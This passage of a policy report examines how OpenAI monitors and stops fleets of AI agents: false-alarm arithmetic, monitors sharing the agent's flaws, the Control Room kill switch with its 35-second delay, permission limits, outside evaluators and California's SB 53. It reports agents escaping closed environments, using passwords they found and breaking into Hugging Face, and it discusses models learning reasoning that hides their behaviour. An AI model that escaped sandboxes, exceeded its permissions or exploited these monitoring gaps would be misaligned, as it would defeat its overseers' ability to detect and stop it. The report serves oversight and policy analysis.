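| Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | People needed to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 750 |
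| 0.1% | 1,200 | 1 in 106 | 76 |
| 0.01% | 120 | 1 in 12 | 8 |
| 0.001% | 12 | About half | 1 or 2 |

At this scale, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would raise 12,000 false alarms and 11 real ones. People who have seen a thousand false alarms in a row are likely to dismiss the next alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore matters more here than raising the share of violations caught from 95% to 98%.

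Layering monitors can greatly reduce false alarms. If a second monitor filters out 99% of the first one's false alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones, people check only about 130 alarms a day, of which 10 are real. But the two monitors together miss nearly two violations a day. The calculation also assumes that the second monitor can detect the first one's mistakes, which is less likely if both tend to flag the same harmless behaviour.

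The random 5% sample helps OpenAI find out what its probes miss, but only if they miss it fairly often. In the example, the first monitor misses 0.6 violations a day, so a 5% sample would include one of them about every 33 days.

Pausing a session takes less effort than checking it. Even 12,000 false alarms would interrupt only 1% of the sessions, so a developer could pause or abandon every flagged session without losing much work. But it would learn little about which alarms were real. Pausing is much more disruptive when thousands of instances belong to one training run, because a single false alarm may stop them all.

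OpenAI asks its staff to pause an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because uncertainty leads to a pause, but it works only if such alerts are rare enough for people to investigate each one. In the system for the long-running model, the monitor can pause a session, and the user decides whether to continue. Because the user wants the work finished, they may be too quick to call an alarm false.

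A developer could also base the number of instances it runs on how many alarms it can check. Eight people can check 128 alarms a day, which is enough for about 290,000 instances if the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, but only about 3,200 if it is 1%.

### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may not recognise the agent's mistakes. If training has taught the model that it may use any password it finds, an agent will use one, and another instance reading the transcript may treat this as normal. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw signs of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts.

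Adding more monitors of the same kind helps little, as with extra votes from copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If one monitor misses 5% of violations and its misses are due to chance, three monitors will all miss only one violation in 8,000. But if four of those five percentage points come from a flaw that every copy shares, the copies will all miss at least one violation in 25, no matter how many there are.

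A different company's model would probably make different mistakes, but there are few such models to choose from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A developer using a competitor's model to monitor its research would also have to send confidential work outside the company, unless it could run the model on its own chips.

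Some checks don't depend on a model's opinion. OpenAI's comparison of transcripts with network records is valuable because, if an agent in a closed environment contacts an outside server, the records show it whether or not any model judges the contact justified. Probes also work differently from a reviewer that reads text, though OpenAI is still testing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. People or models will still need to judge whether an agent has interpreted an ambiguous instruction correctly, because neither kind of check can establish that.

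Training can also make a monitor less useful. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning relies on that reasoning to show why the agent acts. If the software that scores a model during training also sees the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer matches its behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from that software.

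### When every copy has the same flaw

Instances of one model can all fail in the same way on the same day, whereas the careless and dishonest employees in a company of 300,000 fail in different ways and at different times. A flaw triggered only by a certain software update might cause no violations for months and then affect every session that uses the update. The long-run average could still be 12 violations a day, but a team that can handle 12 a day would be overwhelmed by several thousand at once.

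Testing a model before use can't rule out very rare violations either. If 10,000 test sessions contain none, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At 1.2 million sessions a day, that would mean 360 violations a day. To show with the same confidence that there would be no more than one a day, the developer would need about 3.6 million test sessions without a violation, as many as the whole workforce completes in three days. Those sessions would also have to resemble real work. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions never match actual use perfectly, and recommends starting with limited, closely watched use.

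A flaw that all the instances share is easier to study and repair than 300,000 people's separate faults. Once investigators understand one case, they can search all the logs for others like it. The developer can then retrain the model or change its instructions, and every new session will use the corrected version. But a bad correction spreads just as quickly, so the developer has good reason to test each correction on a small share of the instances first.

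If a model has a serious flaw and no correction is ready, the developer may have to stop every instance at once. All their work would stop, including any monitoring done by the same model. Keeping an older model as a backup would limit the loss, but it would do the work less well and might have the same flaw, having either inherited it or passed it on to the newer model.

### Logs, switches and limits

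Instances that run on a developer's own systems are in some ways easier to oversee than people. The developer can record everything they write, while no employer could record its employees' thoughts. At about four bytes per token, 520 billion tokens take up roughly 2 terabytes, about what an ordinary hard disk holds. Storing what the agents read takes more space, but much of that text is repeated.

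The records are useful for an investigation only if nobody can change them. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storage that software can write to once and can't edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express.

Central operation also makes it possible to stop many instances with one instruction. OpenAI introduced such a switch, called Control Room, in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room gives each research job an identification number, which the job includes with every request to a model. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system has ended the job, Control Room rejects the request, and the model generates nothing more for that job. If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked.

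The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. At 20 tokens a second, an instance could write another 700 tokens in that time, enough for several harmful commands. Most of the delay comes before anyone uses the switch. When an OpenAI model reached the internet from a closed environment in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. At the same rate, an instance would write about 21,600 tokens in those 18 minutes.

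OpenAI put the switch in the software that runs its models because that software has few versions and changes slowly, while researchers constantly rewrite their experiments. The switch covers research but not the systems that serve customers, which have separate controls. A cloud company that owns the chips could also cut off a developer's access to them. None of these measures can stop copies running on someone else's hardware, such as copies of models whose weights anyone can download, or undo what an agent has already done.

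A developer can also set limits in advance. It could cap a job at 100 instances or give it a fixed number of chips for its agents to share. Limits on permissions matter at least as much, because one agent with an administrator's password can do more damage than a thousand without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier models should train with no live internet access for now. The company has groups of its strongest models try to break out of closed environments or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from, so that its staff can find weaknesses first.

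### What OpenAI has promised and what it has done

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs. OpenAI acknowledges that no misalignment monitors were active in the tests where the attack began. By 18 August, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) and all tests that involved tools. For Astra, it required monitoring of all use with tools.

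By OpenAI's own account, its monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and test of models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal Codex traffic, by the end of October. In November, the company wrote that it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. It evidently acted quickly on its promise.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and the test was fairly easy because OpenAI had improved the monitors after learning what the agents did. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had dismissed a warning sign in June.

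September's incident is better evidence because the monitors had to detect a breach as it happened, and OpenAI acted on the alarm. The Tribune reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. One detected breach still doesn't show how many the monitors miss.

OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Six weeks later, Raj reported that researchers must link every research job that runs agents to an approved safety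 case. These cases are probably still much less rigorous than those in aviation. OpenAI's own committees, including one made up of members of its foundation's board, oversee the decisions.

Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can access source code, training data, unfinished models and the monitoring systems.

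These agreements fulfil part of a promise, but the evaluators have yet to report. How useful their reports are will depend largely on what they can publish, since Anthropic redacted a lot of evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research.

### What the law requires for internal use

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company governs internal use of its frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

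Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or at another reasonable interval, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internally used models, but the legislature dropped this and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments.

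The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic spent about $1 million on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The amendments also removed the law's whistleblower protections for contractors. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information. Readers may therefore learn how many incidents agents caused, but not which developers ran those agents.

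None of these duties requires a developer to report how many instances it runs or how much compute it uses. A company could describe its safeguards in its risk summary without giving either number. The state might then know that a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of sessions, but not whether the company needs one person or a hundred to check the alarms. California's rules don't determine what developers have to report under New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 or the EU's code of practice.

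Companies also have some discretion over what their frameworks cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk process to released models, but to internally used models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. This scope looks narrow after the July attack, although that attack might well have fallen within it.

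California has also gone to court, suing OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. This is the state's allegation, and the court has not yet decided the case. The suit could bring out internal records that SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish.

Voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps even for products that anyone can use. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information in 240 safety-related fields across the 30 agents in their index and found none for 135. Only four of the agents had their own safety evaluations, as opposed to evaluations of the underlying model. The index covers products available by the end of 2025 and excludes those that companies use only internally, so it leaves out the agents that do the developers' own research.
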